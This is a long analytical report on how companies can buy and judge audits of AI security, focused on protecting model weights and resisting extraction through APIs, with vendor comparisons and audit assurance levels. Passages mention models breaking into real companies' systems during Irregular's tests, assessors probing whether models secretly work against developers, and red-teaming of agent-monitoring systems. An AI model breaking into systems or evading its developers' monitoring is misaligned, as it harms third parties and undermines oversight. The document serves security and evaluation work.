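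The other three offer less to someone worried about theft. Bridewell's *AI/LLM Penetration Testing Service* covers prompt injection, data leaks, misuse and connections to other systems. Guidehouse's article *Model forensics and the new frontier of AI trust* warns that rivals could replicate a bank's fraud detection or risk models by querying them. It recommends protecting weights, testing for attacks on the model and monitoring its behaviour, but doesn't specify which of these Guidehouse would do for a client. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes testing what leading models can do in cyberattacks and how well they withstand attackers. It has no itemised theft audit, although the firm's chief executive co-wrote RAND's framework for protecting weights.

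| Firm | Review of access to weights | Extraction test | Test of query-pattern monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOActive | Yes | Yes, on a separate page | Partly: checks whether unusual use is visible |
| KoreLogic | Not named; reviews training and serving systems | Yes, as a supporting capability | No |
| Quarkslab | Partly: attacks servers and APIs | Yes | No |
| NetSPI | Not named | Yes, in custom work | No |
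| Trail of Bits | Yes, within a wider review | No | No |
| Bridewell | No | No | No |
| Guidehouse | Recommends protecting weights | Recommends testing | Recommends monitoring, not a test of it |
| Irregular | Not itemised | Not itemised | No |

The table compares what firms advertise, which may omit work they would do or include work that none of their current staff have done. Before signing, the lender could ask each firm for an anonymised report on a model it has copied, including the number of queries and the control's score. A firm that has done this work should be able to provide one easily.

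### What OWASP tells buyers to look for

In February 2026, OWASP published a buyer's guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. It covers consultancies and automated tools, and separates simple systems such as chatbots from advanced ones such as agents that can take actions.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes how to tell good vendors from weak ones. A good vendor runs reproducible tests over several turns of conversation, finds new problems through custom work, explains what each failure would mean for the business, and has a person verify every serious finding. A weak vendor passes off a stock collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) as original work, promises complete coverage or one-click testing, or checks only what a model writes when the model can also take actions.

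Most of these signs also apply to theft audits. The equivalent of running a stock jailbreak collection would be running an open-source extraction tool on its default settings and reporting that it failed to copy the model. Reproducibility matters even more here, because a client can't judge a failed extraction test without seeing how the testers trained their copy.

The metrics are poorly suited to theft audits, because none of the examples that Help Net Security reports measures theft. For simple systems, the examples are how often jailbreaks succeed, how often attackers get past filters, how often the model hallucinates and how serious any leaks of sensitive data are. For advanced systems, they include how often an agent uses its tools unsafely and how often one agent corrupts another. A vendor could score perfectly on all of them without ever checking the fidelity of a copy, what it cost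 to make or how many answers a copier collected before someone closed the account.

The guide is more useful on how vendors handle a client's data. According to Help Net Security, buyers should get specific answers about how long a vendor keeps data, who can see it and whether any of it goes to an outside model provider. An extraction team might well use a commercial language model to judge whether two answers match, which would send the client's questions and answers to another company, possibly a competitor.

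Two weeks after the guide appeared, the German testing firm usd criticised it in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026). usd argues that the guide divides systems too crudely into simple and advanced, gives automated tools too much prominence, and looks at AI in isolation from the applications and permissions around it. usd sells human testers' time, so it has a reason to play down tools. But its complaint about isolation is a good one, especially for theft, because a test of the chatbot alone would never find a copy of the weights in an old backup.

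### When the tester has something else to sell

Some firms that test models also sell protection for them. Quarkslab sells extraction tests and QShield, a product it advertises as protecting weights from extraction and cloning, so a bad test result is also a chance to sell QShield. This is no reason to avoid such a firm, since people who build defences often understand attacks well, but the client should check that the product fits the finding. Most of QShield's listed uses concern models that run on phones, devices or other machines outside the owner's control. If the finding is that an API returns exact probabilities, making the model file harder to read will not fix it.

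The lender can reduce this conflict of interest quite cheaply by setting the pass mark before the test, getting the code and data afterwards and, if it buys the tester's own defence, having a different firm do the retest.

Irregular has a similar conflict of interest on a larger scale. It tests models for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has raised $80 million to build defences, and wrote a white paper with Anthropic on using confidential computing to protect data and weights. If Irregular audited a system built on the paper's design, it would partly be assessing its own advice.

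Another danger is that several developers can depend on the same tester. In May 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later described all of these breaches as the same issue. According to OpenAI, a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation. These weren't theft audits, but a theft auditor who reuses the same tools and accounts for every client could expose them all in the same way.

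The clients' customers learned about it slowly. According to Constantin, Irregular told the developers in late July, and they went public one at a time over seven weeks, with Google last. In early August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm had declined to say whether other clients were affected. If both accounts are right, Irregular had already told Google by then. It may have been keeping a client's confidence, which clients generally want. But a client also needs to know as soon as a fault in the tester's equipment is discovered on another client's job, and the contract can require the tester to disclose the fault without naming the other client.

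Model developers are also buying testing tools. OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes an open-source library for testing applications built on language models, and build automated security testing into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In *Promptfoo joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo welcomed the deal as a way to continue their work. A built-in test is convenient for a company checking its own chatbot, and it may work well. But it isn't independent evidence about OpenAI's own security, and a company comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's might prefer a tool that neither of them owns. The open-source version helps because anyone can read the tests.

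This arrangement may become common. In a March 2026 survey of 302 security chiefs by BCG and the expert network GLG, AI laboratories and established security companies were the leading suppliers of AI tools, while fewer than 40 percent of respondents turned to cloud companies or startups.

### What companies say they worry about

Most of the recent surveys on AI security come from companies that sell it. SandboxAQ paid for the survey reported in BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) and Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn't*. Darktrace published its own results in *Chapter 1* of a 2026 report, and Pentera, which sells automated security testing, published its own in *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). The IBM Institute for Business Value worked with the security company Palo Alto Networks on a survey that the website State of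 AI summarises. The World Economic Forum, whose findings are reported in Briefly's *Businesses are finally asking whether their AI is secure*, has less to gain from alarming people.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ, 2025 | 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU | Has your organisation done a full security assessment specific to AI? | 28% had |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Business leaders | Do you assess AI tools' security before deploying them? | 64% did, up from 37% a year earlier |
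| Darktrace, 2026 | Security professionals in several countries | What are your top concerns about AI? | Exposed sensitive data, 61%; misuse of AI tools, 51%; tampering with models, 34% |
| IBM and Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 1,000 top executives | Which parts of your AI are unprotected? | Development and training, 56%; models in use, 48% |
| Pentera, 2026 | 300 respondents, on US enterprises | What do you spend on security each year? | $2.48 million on average, about $300,000 of it on penetration testing |

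The first two results are compatible because the questions differ. Sending a supplier a questionnaire probably counts as assessing a tool, but not as a full assessment. The IBM figures may be less alarming than they sound, because an executive who calls model training "unprotected" could mean anything from shared passwords to the lack of a Palo Alto Networks product.

Darktrace's published list of eight concerns does not include model theft. Perhaps few respondents worry about it, or the questionnaire did not offer it as an answer. By contrast, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work in which practitioners worried most about theft and about attackers corrupting their training data. The results probably differ because the researchers asked different people. Those who build models think about losing one, while security chiefs think about employees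 pasting customer records into a chatbot.

Awareness was also patchy in those years. In an older interview study that the same paper cites, nearly two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24 percent had never heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named. Those figures are too old to describe companies today, and recent academic evidence is thin. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve professionals, some recruited through posters at a 2023 conference. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models. A background in machine learning made no clear difference, but with only twelve people, even a large difference could easily go undetected.

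The headline figures also combine companies with different needs. A frontier developer needs testers who can imitate a foreign intelligence service, and after the events at Irregular it might want more than one firm. The lender needs someone to check its permissions, copy its scoring model and test whether anyone notices. A company that rents its model needs evidence about the provider and a test of whatever it has built on top. A survey of how many clients of each kind exist, and what a stolen model would cost them, would be far more useful to a consultancy than another survey of how many executives are worried.

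### Is the market too focused on prompt injection?

The lender can buy an extraction test for its scoring model, but it has to know to ask for one. Half the firms in the comparison will try to copy a model, while Bridewell's service is mainly about misusing language models and KoreLogic's core tests concentrate on prompts and agents. If the lender orders "AI penetration testing", it may get a competent test of its chatbot and wrongly assume that the testers also attacked the scoring model.

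The testers' skills may be a bigger problem. Kakkad and colleagues describe both security and machine learning professionals as lacking the tools or knowledge for thorough penetration tests of AI. Testing extraction resistance means trying to train a good copy of the model, and an expert at breaking into web applications may never have trained one. If that person fails to copy the lender's language model, the failure is weak evidence that the model is hard to copy. The lender should ask who will train the copy and what models that person has trained before.

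*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on what a red team should cover, how to structure the exercise or how to judge the results, and cites concerns that some exercises are more for show than for protection. This makes the statement of work more important.

Testing the monitoring is a clearer gap, because none of the eight firms advertises a proper test of it. Such a test needs no new techniques, since firms that run ordinary red-team exercises already know how to keep a test secret and record when staff respond. They would also need realistic queries, enough customer accounts and a contract long enough for a slow extraction campaign. Perhaps few clients have asked for this, and one who did would probably have to help design the test.

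### Repeated tests are not monitoring

Several consultancies already sell repeated tests of AI systems. IOActive will rerun its tests on an agreed schedule and after every new model, tool or data source. NetSPI sells continuous testing of AI applications, and its data sheet *AI/ML Penetration Testing* (2024) recommends monthly tests of features that use language models. These services address a common complaint, made by Guidehouse among others, that consultancies test once while models and their operating environments keep changing.

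Repeated tests are good at catching accidental changes. If one of the lender's engineers restores the extra decimal places in the API's answers, the next test should find them. But IOActive measures repairs by rerunning the same tests. Unless the testers are also free to adapt their attack, the results can make a model look better protected against theft than it is.

No schedule of tests can show the lender whether somebody is copying its model now. With quarterly tests, a rival could start the slow 50-day campaign described earlier after the January test and finish before the one in April. The lender has to monitor for copying every day with its own systems, and a consultant can only check whether those systems would detect it.

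Some companies sell monitoring. HiddenLayer offers a platform that it says detects and mitigates "IP theft", prompt injection and other attacks without needing access to the client's data or models. This might suit a company with no staff to build a detector, but it doesn't replace an audit. Someone other than HiddenLayer should test the platform with a simulated extraction campaign and measure how many honest customers it flags.

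Monitoring is also weak in the systems where companies build and store their models. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. Such rules describe what a known attack looks like in the logs, and security teams often share them. Without them, the lender has to write its own. An auditor could write some of these rules for the lender, one for each action that got the testers closer to the weights, such as downloading the model from an account that had never opened it.

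### Results that nobody can compare

Researchers have many ways to measure extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) devotes a section to metrics for attacks and defences, and Zhao and colleagues include measures of how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. Consultancies have numbers to report but no agreed way of producing them, so a client can't compare two reports.

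Suppose two firms test the lender's scoring model and report these invented results:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Applicants used to judge the copy | Typical | Self-employed only |
| Fidelity of the copy | 97% | 84% |
| Fidelity of a control that never saw the API's answers | 97% | 70% |

Firm A's control did just as well as its copy, so the API's answers revealed nothing useful about typical applicants. Firm B gained 14 percentage points on the applicants the lender is best at judging, with only a tenth of the queries. Firm A's headline looks much worse for the lender, so if both firms had left out the last row, the lender would probably have worried about the wrong report.

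A common measure wouldn't need a common pass mark. A safe with the US rating TL-30, for example, has withstood skilled testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes of working time. A jeweller can use the rating to compare two safes, but still has to judge whether 30 minutes is enough. For models, an industry body could define a few attackers, each with a budget in queries and money, and require every report to give the results for a copy and a control. Language models would be harder to standardise than scoring models because a copy's fidelity is harder to measure.

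Until someone does this, the lender can create its own standard by giving every bidder the same query budgets, applicant groups and control. It can then compare results from year to year, even if it changes firms.

### When the model belongs to a provider

A company that rents a model can't inspect the servers that run it, but may still be accountable to its own customers for security. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study with fifteen participants, found that companies couldn't assure clients that their AI was secure because their own suppliers had given them no such assurance. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this problem is, but it follows directly from renting a model that runs on servers the company can't inspect.

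In its advice on scoping penetration tests, the Cloud Security Alliance notes that established model providers secure their own APIs and external networks. The customer still has to protect its access keys, handle the model's answers safely and monitor usage, if only to avoid a huge bill. An ordinary consultancy can test all of that. IOActive also tests rented models for data leaks and prompt injection, though such a test can't show who at the provider can open a file.

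Contracts and the provider's own reports can fill some of the gap. Suppose the lender keeps its adapted language model on a provider's servers:

| What the lender can't see | What it can ask for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach its adapted model | An independent report, such as a SOC 2 Type II, that covers the servers storing customers' models | Anything outside the report's scope or after its end date |
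| Whether someone has broken in | A duty to notify the lender within a fixed time, including about breaches at the provider's suppliers | Thefts that the provider hasn't noticed |
| What happens to its prompts and training data | Limits on storage and use, and written confirmation of deletion | Copies that the provider has forgotten |
| Whether a customer could copy the adapted model | Written permission to run an extraction test on it | Whether the provider's own monitoring would react |
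| Who pays for a theft | A liability limit that reflects what the model cost | Money can't make the model secret again |

The notification clause is especially valuable because providers can otherwise largely choose when to disclose a problem. The four developers in the Irregular affair learned of the same fault at about the same time, but their public statements came weeks apart. The clause should also cover partial losses, since Fireworks' customers would have wanted to know about incomplete weights even though nobody could run them.

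Questionnaires are cheaper than contract negotiations but easy to get wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* suggests asking suppliers whether their products have had security tests designed for language models, and how they secure the development and deployment of those models. A supplier whose product had been tested only for prompt injection could honestly answer yes to the first question. The *Vendor questionnaire* template from the AI security company GLACIS includes a summary of model security that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, output filters and robustness, but not theft. The lender should add a more specific question, such as when an outside tester last tried to reach the servers that store customers' adapted models, and ask to see the scope of that test.

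A provider may refuse all of this. A lender that spends $50,000 a year with one of the largest providers will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, while a smaller hosting company may negotiate. If the adapted model is valuable enough, the lender can move it to servers the lender controls, but then becomes responsible for security that the provider may have handled better.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

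Many companies have no model worth stealing. According to Help Net Security's account of the OWASP guide, most business AI systems are still simple, such as customer chatbots, internal assistants and tools that search company documents. Often the company has only written some instructions and connected a rented model to its files. A rival would gain very little by copying such a chatbot's behaviour, but a stranger who tricked it into revealing those files could do real harm.

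The surveys support this order of priorities. Data leaks came first in both the World Economic Forum's and Darktrace's results. Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* states in its full title that 92 percent of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents. An attacker can do more with an agent that can send email or change records than with a chatbot that only talks. Consultancies that concentrate on prompts and agents may be selling what most of their clients need.

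Budgets are also limited. The average company in Pentera's survey spends $300,000 on penetration testing, and that has to cover its website, office network and everything else. A £32,000 theft audit would take more than a tenth of it. Pentera surveyed US enterprises, so a small lender may have much less to spend.

Surveys of what worries security chiefs are an imperfect guide to spending, though. Leaks of customer records often become public, but if a rival copies a company's model through its API, the company may notice only that it is losing business. Security chiefs may also not know which models are valuable, since the people who do know tend to be those who run lending or pricing.

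A little testing for model theft can be worth the money even where theft is the smaller risk. Suppose the lender's chatbot can open the records of 20,000 borrowers, a leak would cost $100 per borrower, and the chance of a leak is 5 percent a year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a stolen scoring model would cost $500,000 in lost business and the chance of theft is 2 percent a year, the expected loss from theft is only $10,000 a year. If five days of prompt injection testing and the resulting repairs halve the risk of a leak, they save $50,000 a year, or $10,000 per day of testing. If one day spent copying the scoring model leads the lender to return coarser scores, and this removes 80 percent of the theft risk, that day of testing saves $8,000 a year.

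These probabilities are guesses, and the calculation ignores the cost of repairs. But it shows how a risk ten times smaller can still be worth one day of a tester's time if the fix is simple. On the same figures, the lender would find it much harder to justify four days spent copying its language model, most of which anyone can already download.

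## How much confidence does an audit report deserve?

A clean audit report means that one team, working within a set budget, had found nothing serious by a certain date. In September 2013, assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. By Christmas, thieves had used a refrigeration contractor's login to get in and copy the details of about 40 million cards. The assessors may still have been right about everything they checked.

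How reassuring a clean report is depends mostly on how likely the audit was to find a problem. Suppose 30 out of 100 similar lenders have a serious weakness, and an audit finds such a weakness 60 percent of the time. It exposes 18 of the 30, and the other 82 lenders get clean reports. Twelve of those 82, or 15 percent, still have the weakness. A better or worse audit changes the result a lot:

| Chance that the audit finds an existing weakness | Chance that a lender with a clean report still has one |
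|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 95% | 2% |

Nobody knows the real detection rate, but the lender could estimate part of it by hiding ten dummy copies of its model before the audit and counting how many the auditor reports. If the auditor finds only four, the search for copies was weak, even if the report makes it look thorough.

### When a report goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions behind it, and to lapse automatically once one of them stops being true. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Different changes invalidate different parts of the lender's report:

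| Change at the lender | Findings that lapse | Findings that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| It retrains the scoring model | The list of copies, and the fidelity figures from the extraction test | Staff permissions, if the new files sit in the same storage |
| The API starts listing the main reasons for each score | The extraction results, since the reasons reveal which inputs matter | Everything about stored files |
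| A partner bank gets a copy to run on its own servers | The list of copies and of who can read them | The extraction test on the lender's own API |

A single expiry date for an audit report makes little sense, because some of what it covers changes faster than the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance, plus a fresh review after each release or serious incident and automatic monitoring of API settings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a frontier developer would have made about three major releases since a year-old report was written.

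A report can also mislead on the day it appears if the auditor examined the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company with a well-protected public API whose weight storage and internal code are comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the API could describe it accurately and still miss that the company's model is easy to steal.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

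Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Most of the paper's sample conclusions are about what a model can do, so the last two columns below apply the paper's general description of each level to the security of model weights.

| Level | Length | Access and evidence | What it could establish about weights | What it could miss |
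|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, written statements, an organisation chart, a few interviews | The company has a security policy, with no glaring gaps in the documents | Staff who ignore the policy; copies nobody mentions |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | The controls that the auditor sampled work in practice | Problems in systems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
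| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | All the important protections work, and keep working | Sabotaged monitoring; tampered hardware from a supplier |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | The protections work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Entirely new methods of evasion |

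A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with AAL-2 expected to become feasible by the middle of 2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but the paper called both dates uncertain.

An AAL-1 audit is weak evidence that a model is protected against theft, because the auditor might read that the weights exist in three places and never look for a fourth. Sampling at AAL-2 is better but can easily miss a single unprotected copy. If a company has 40 storage locations and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of missing that copy is 75 percent. If there are three such copies in different locations, the chance of missing them all is 41 percent.

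Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. Its levels also aren't designed for a lender with a small scoring model. But the lender can ask the same question about its own report: what did the auditor check, and what was the auditor only told? For example, the auditor might have written "four people can download the model" after trying every account, or because the head of data science said so in a meeting.

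### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. A developer that spends $200 million training a model can afford a $1 million audit, which is half a percent of the training cost. For the lender, even $300,000 would be 15 percent of what it spent on its model. Brundage and colleagues say automation and reusable tools may lower the price, though auditors may then spend the savings on more computing. They also say a cheaper, less certain audit is sometimes the right choice if a mistake would do little harm.

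Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because giving auditors access can create a new route for theft. Besides the usual precautions, such as monitored devices, the paper recommends splitting sensitive information among different auditors and penalising anyone who mishandles it. A more ambitious approach uses confidential computing to let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

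Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up substantial credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses. Any developer that gives an evaluator access to its weights should expect similar attempts on the evaluator.

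Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, and that an accreditation programme could certify auditors by level and speciality. They also want a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the US. Accreditation would help clients recognise a good auditor, but training enough auditors would take years, and they worry that rapid growth could turn auditing into box-ticking.

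In autumn 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 person-weeks for one question at one company, compared with four for the lender's whole audit.

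### Auditing from the inside

A company can also check itself through an internal audit function, a team that examines the rest of the company and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. Gomez and colleagues consider how frontier developers could set one up, and most of the trade-offs apply to smaller companies too:

| | Internal audit | External audit |
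|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anything in a plan that the board approves | Whatever the contract covers |
| Frequency | Yearly, quarterly, after an incident or continuous | Usually a fixed engagement |
| Access | In principle unrestricted | Whatever the company grants |
| Independence | Reports to the board, but works for the company | No job to lose, but may want the next contract |

Gomez and colleagues sort internal audits by whether they examine the model's behaviour, the systems around the model or the company's governance. Audits of weight protection and API abuse prevention fall in the second group. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about these systems to go out of date more slowly than findings about a model's behaviour, and they think ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. That is probably right for passwords, storage and logs, but it is less true of extraction tests, because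 a new attack or API setting can make the result worthless.

The main advantage of an internal team is that it can run small checks more often than anyone would hire a consultancy to do them. If somebody checks former employees' accounts once a year, an account left open by mistake stays open for six months on average. A monthly check reduces that to about two weeks and takes the lender's own staff perhaps an hour.

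Using internal auditors also avoids exposing secrets to another company, though they don't need to see everything either. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between policies and organisation charts, internal procedures, staff interviews and incident records, and technical material such as code and logs. A company can give more people access to policies and organisation charts than to technical material, and restrict the most sensitive material much as it would for an outside auditor.

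Internal auditors' independence is more doubtful. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research warning that it may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An auditor who reports to the head of data science will find it awkward to write that the data science team keeps model weights on its laptops. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a senior internal auditor who answers to the board and brings in outside specialists. At the lender, an employee who reports directly to the board could check accounts and copies of the model every month. Once a year, an outside firm could try to copy the model and repeat a few of the employee's checks, chosen at random.

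### Do audits prevent breaches?

There is little direct evidence that audits or penetration tests prevent breaches, even in ordinary cybersecurity. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security controls, make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. But careful organisations are probably more likely to apply for the certificate, so some of this difference would exist without it. The basic certificate also relies on a self-assessment questionnaire, so the figure is better evidence for the controls than for outside testing. Comparisons can also be biased against audits, because a company that improves its logs after an audit will notice breaches it used to miss.

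Assigning audits at random would remove the first bias, but the trial would have to be very large. If 5 percent of companies suffer a breach each year and audits reduce that to 4 percent, researchers would need about 6,700 audited companies and as many unaudited ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. If audits halved the rate, about 900 in each group would be enough.

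Other fields have better evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones it hadn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, and the cost of injuries was 26 percent lower. Inspections can therefore reduce harm, but this result may not carry over to AI security audits. Consultants can't fine a company as state inspectors can, and thieves, unlike accidents, will look for another route when they find one closed.

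We know more about whether outsiders find flaws. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise that two people carried out at OpenAI. Both companies have large security teams, so an outside test at the lender would very likely find flaws too. The test can help prevent a theft only if the lender fixes those flaws.

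These results carry over best to access controls, which are mostly ordinary security. For extraction, a more practical measure is the price of copying the model. Counting thefts before and after audits won't work because owners may never learn that somebody copied their model. If a copy of the same quality costs testers $10,000 before the lender changes its API and $60,000 afterwards, the audit has improved security, even if no rival was planning an attack.

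### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside assessors would work on their premises. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's staff have "employee-like access", and Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

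| Assessor | Host | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks and publish the results | Six staff |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Many details still open in September |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
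| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, test its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

As the companies and assessors describe them, none of these tasks includes checking whether somebody could steal the weights or copy a model through its API. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Testing how well OpenAI monitors its own models might show whether it would notice an AI agent copying files out of the company, but not whether it would notice a contractor doing so. METR's broad access at Anthropic could lead it to a badly protected copy of the weights by chance, but looking for one isn't part of its described work, so the presence of an embedded assessor shouldn't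 reassure a customer worried about theft.

OpenAI's assessors also have less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than employee-level access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that the two levels of access aren't comparable. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair, since OpenAI had no legal duty to do any of this.

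The assessors may publish their findings, within limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove material in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, though METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

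One of Apollo Research's conditions is that it can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The same rule would cause trouble in a theft audit. If an engineer told an auditor that colleagues keep old weights on their laptops, the auditor would need to find such a laptop, or get the company to confirm the practice, before mentioning the problem in public.

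### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the client's fees has a reason to go easy on the client. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it avoids this by refusing payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts free access to models and computing. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and equipment.

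Accenture's position is less clear. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding it. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose a lot of business if the relationship went bad. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

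Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

The best evidence on how much to trust an audit report comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random,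 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. It also involved a quantity that a second team could measure again. Somebody can likewise recheck whether a contractor's password works, but a half-hearted attempt to copy a model is harder to expose. The lender has no charity or central fund to pay for its audit. It could still pay a fixed fee in advance, let a bank that relies on its scores choose the auditor, and have a second firm repeat one or two tests without warning the first.

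### Who sees the report

Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Transluce will work this way and give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Secrecy is easier to justify for a theft audit than for most audits, at least until the owner has fixed the problems, because the findings would help a thief.

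Redaction can also hide the evidence for a conclusion, so that readers have to trust the reviewer's reasoning. In November, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and was free to disagree with Anthropic. METR accepted that the risks of catastrophe from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In METR's separate report on the pace of Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

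Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on opaque judgements, especially while the science of AI loss of control is immature. Her argument is weaker for access controls, where auditors have decades of shared practice, but strong for extraction tests, which have no agreed method. Any summary of those tests that customers see should therefore include the scores of both the copy and the control.

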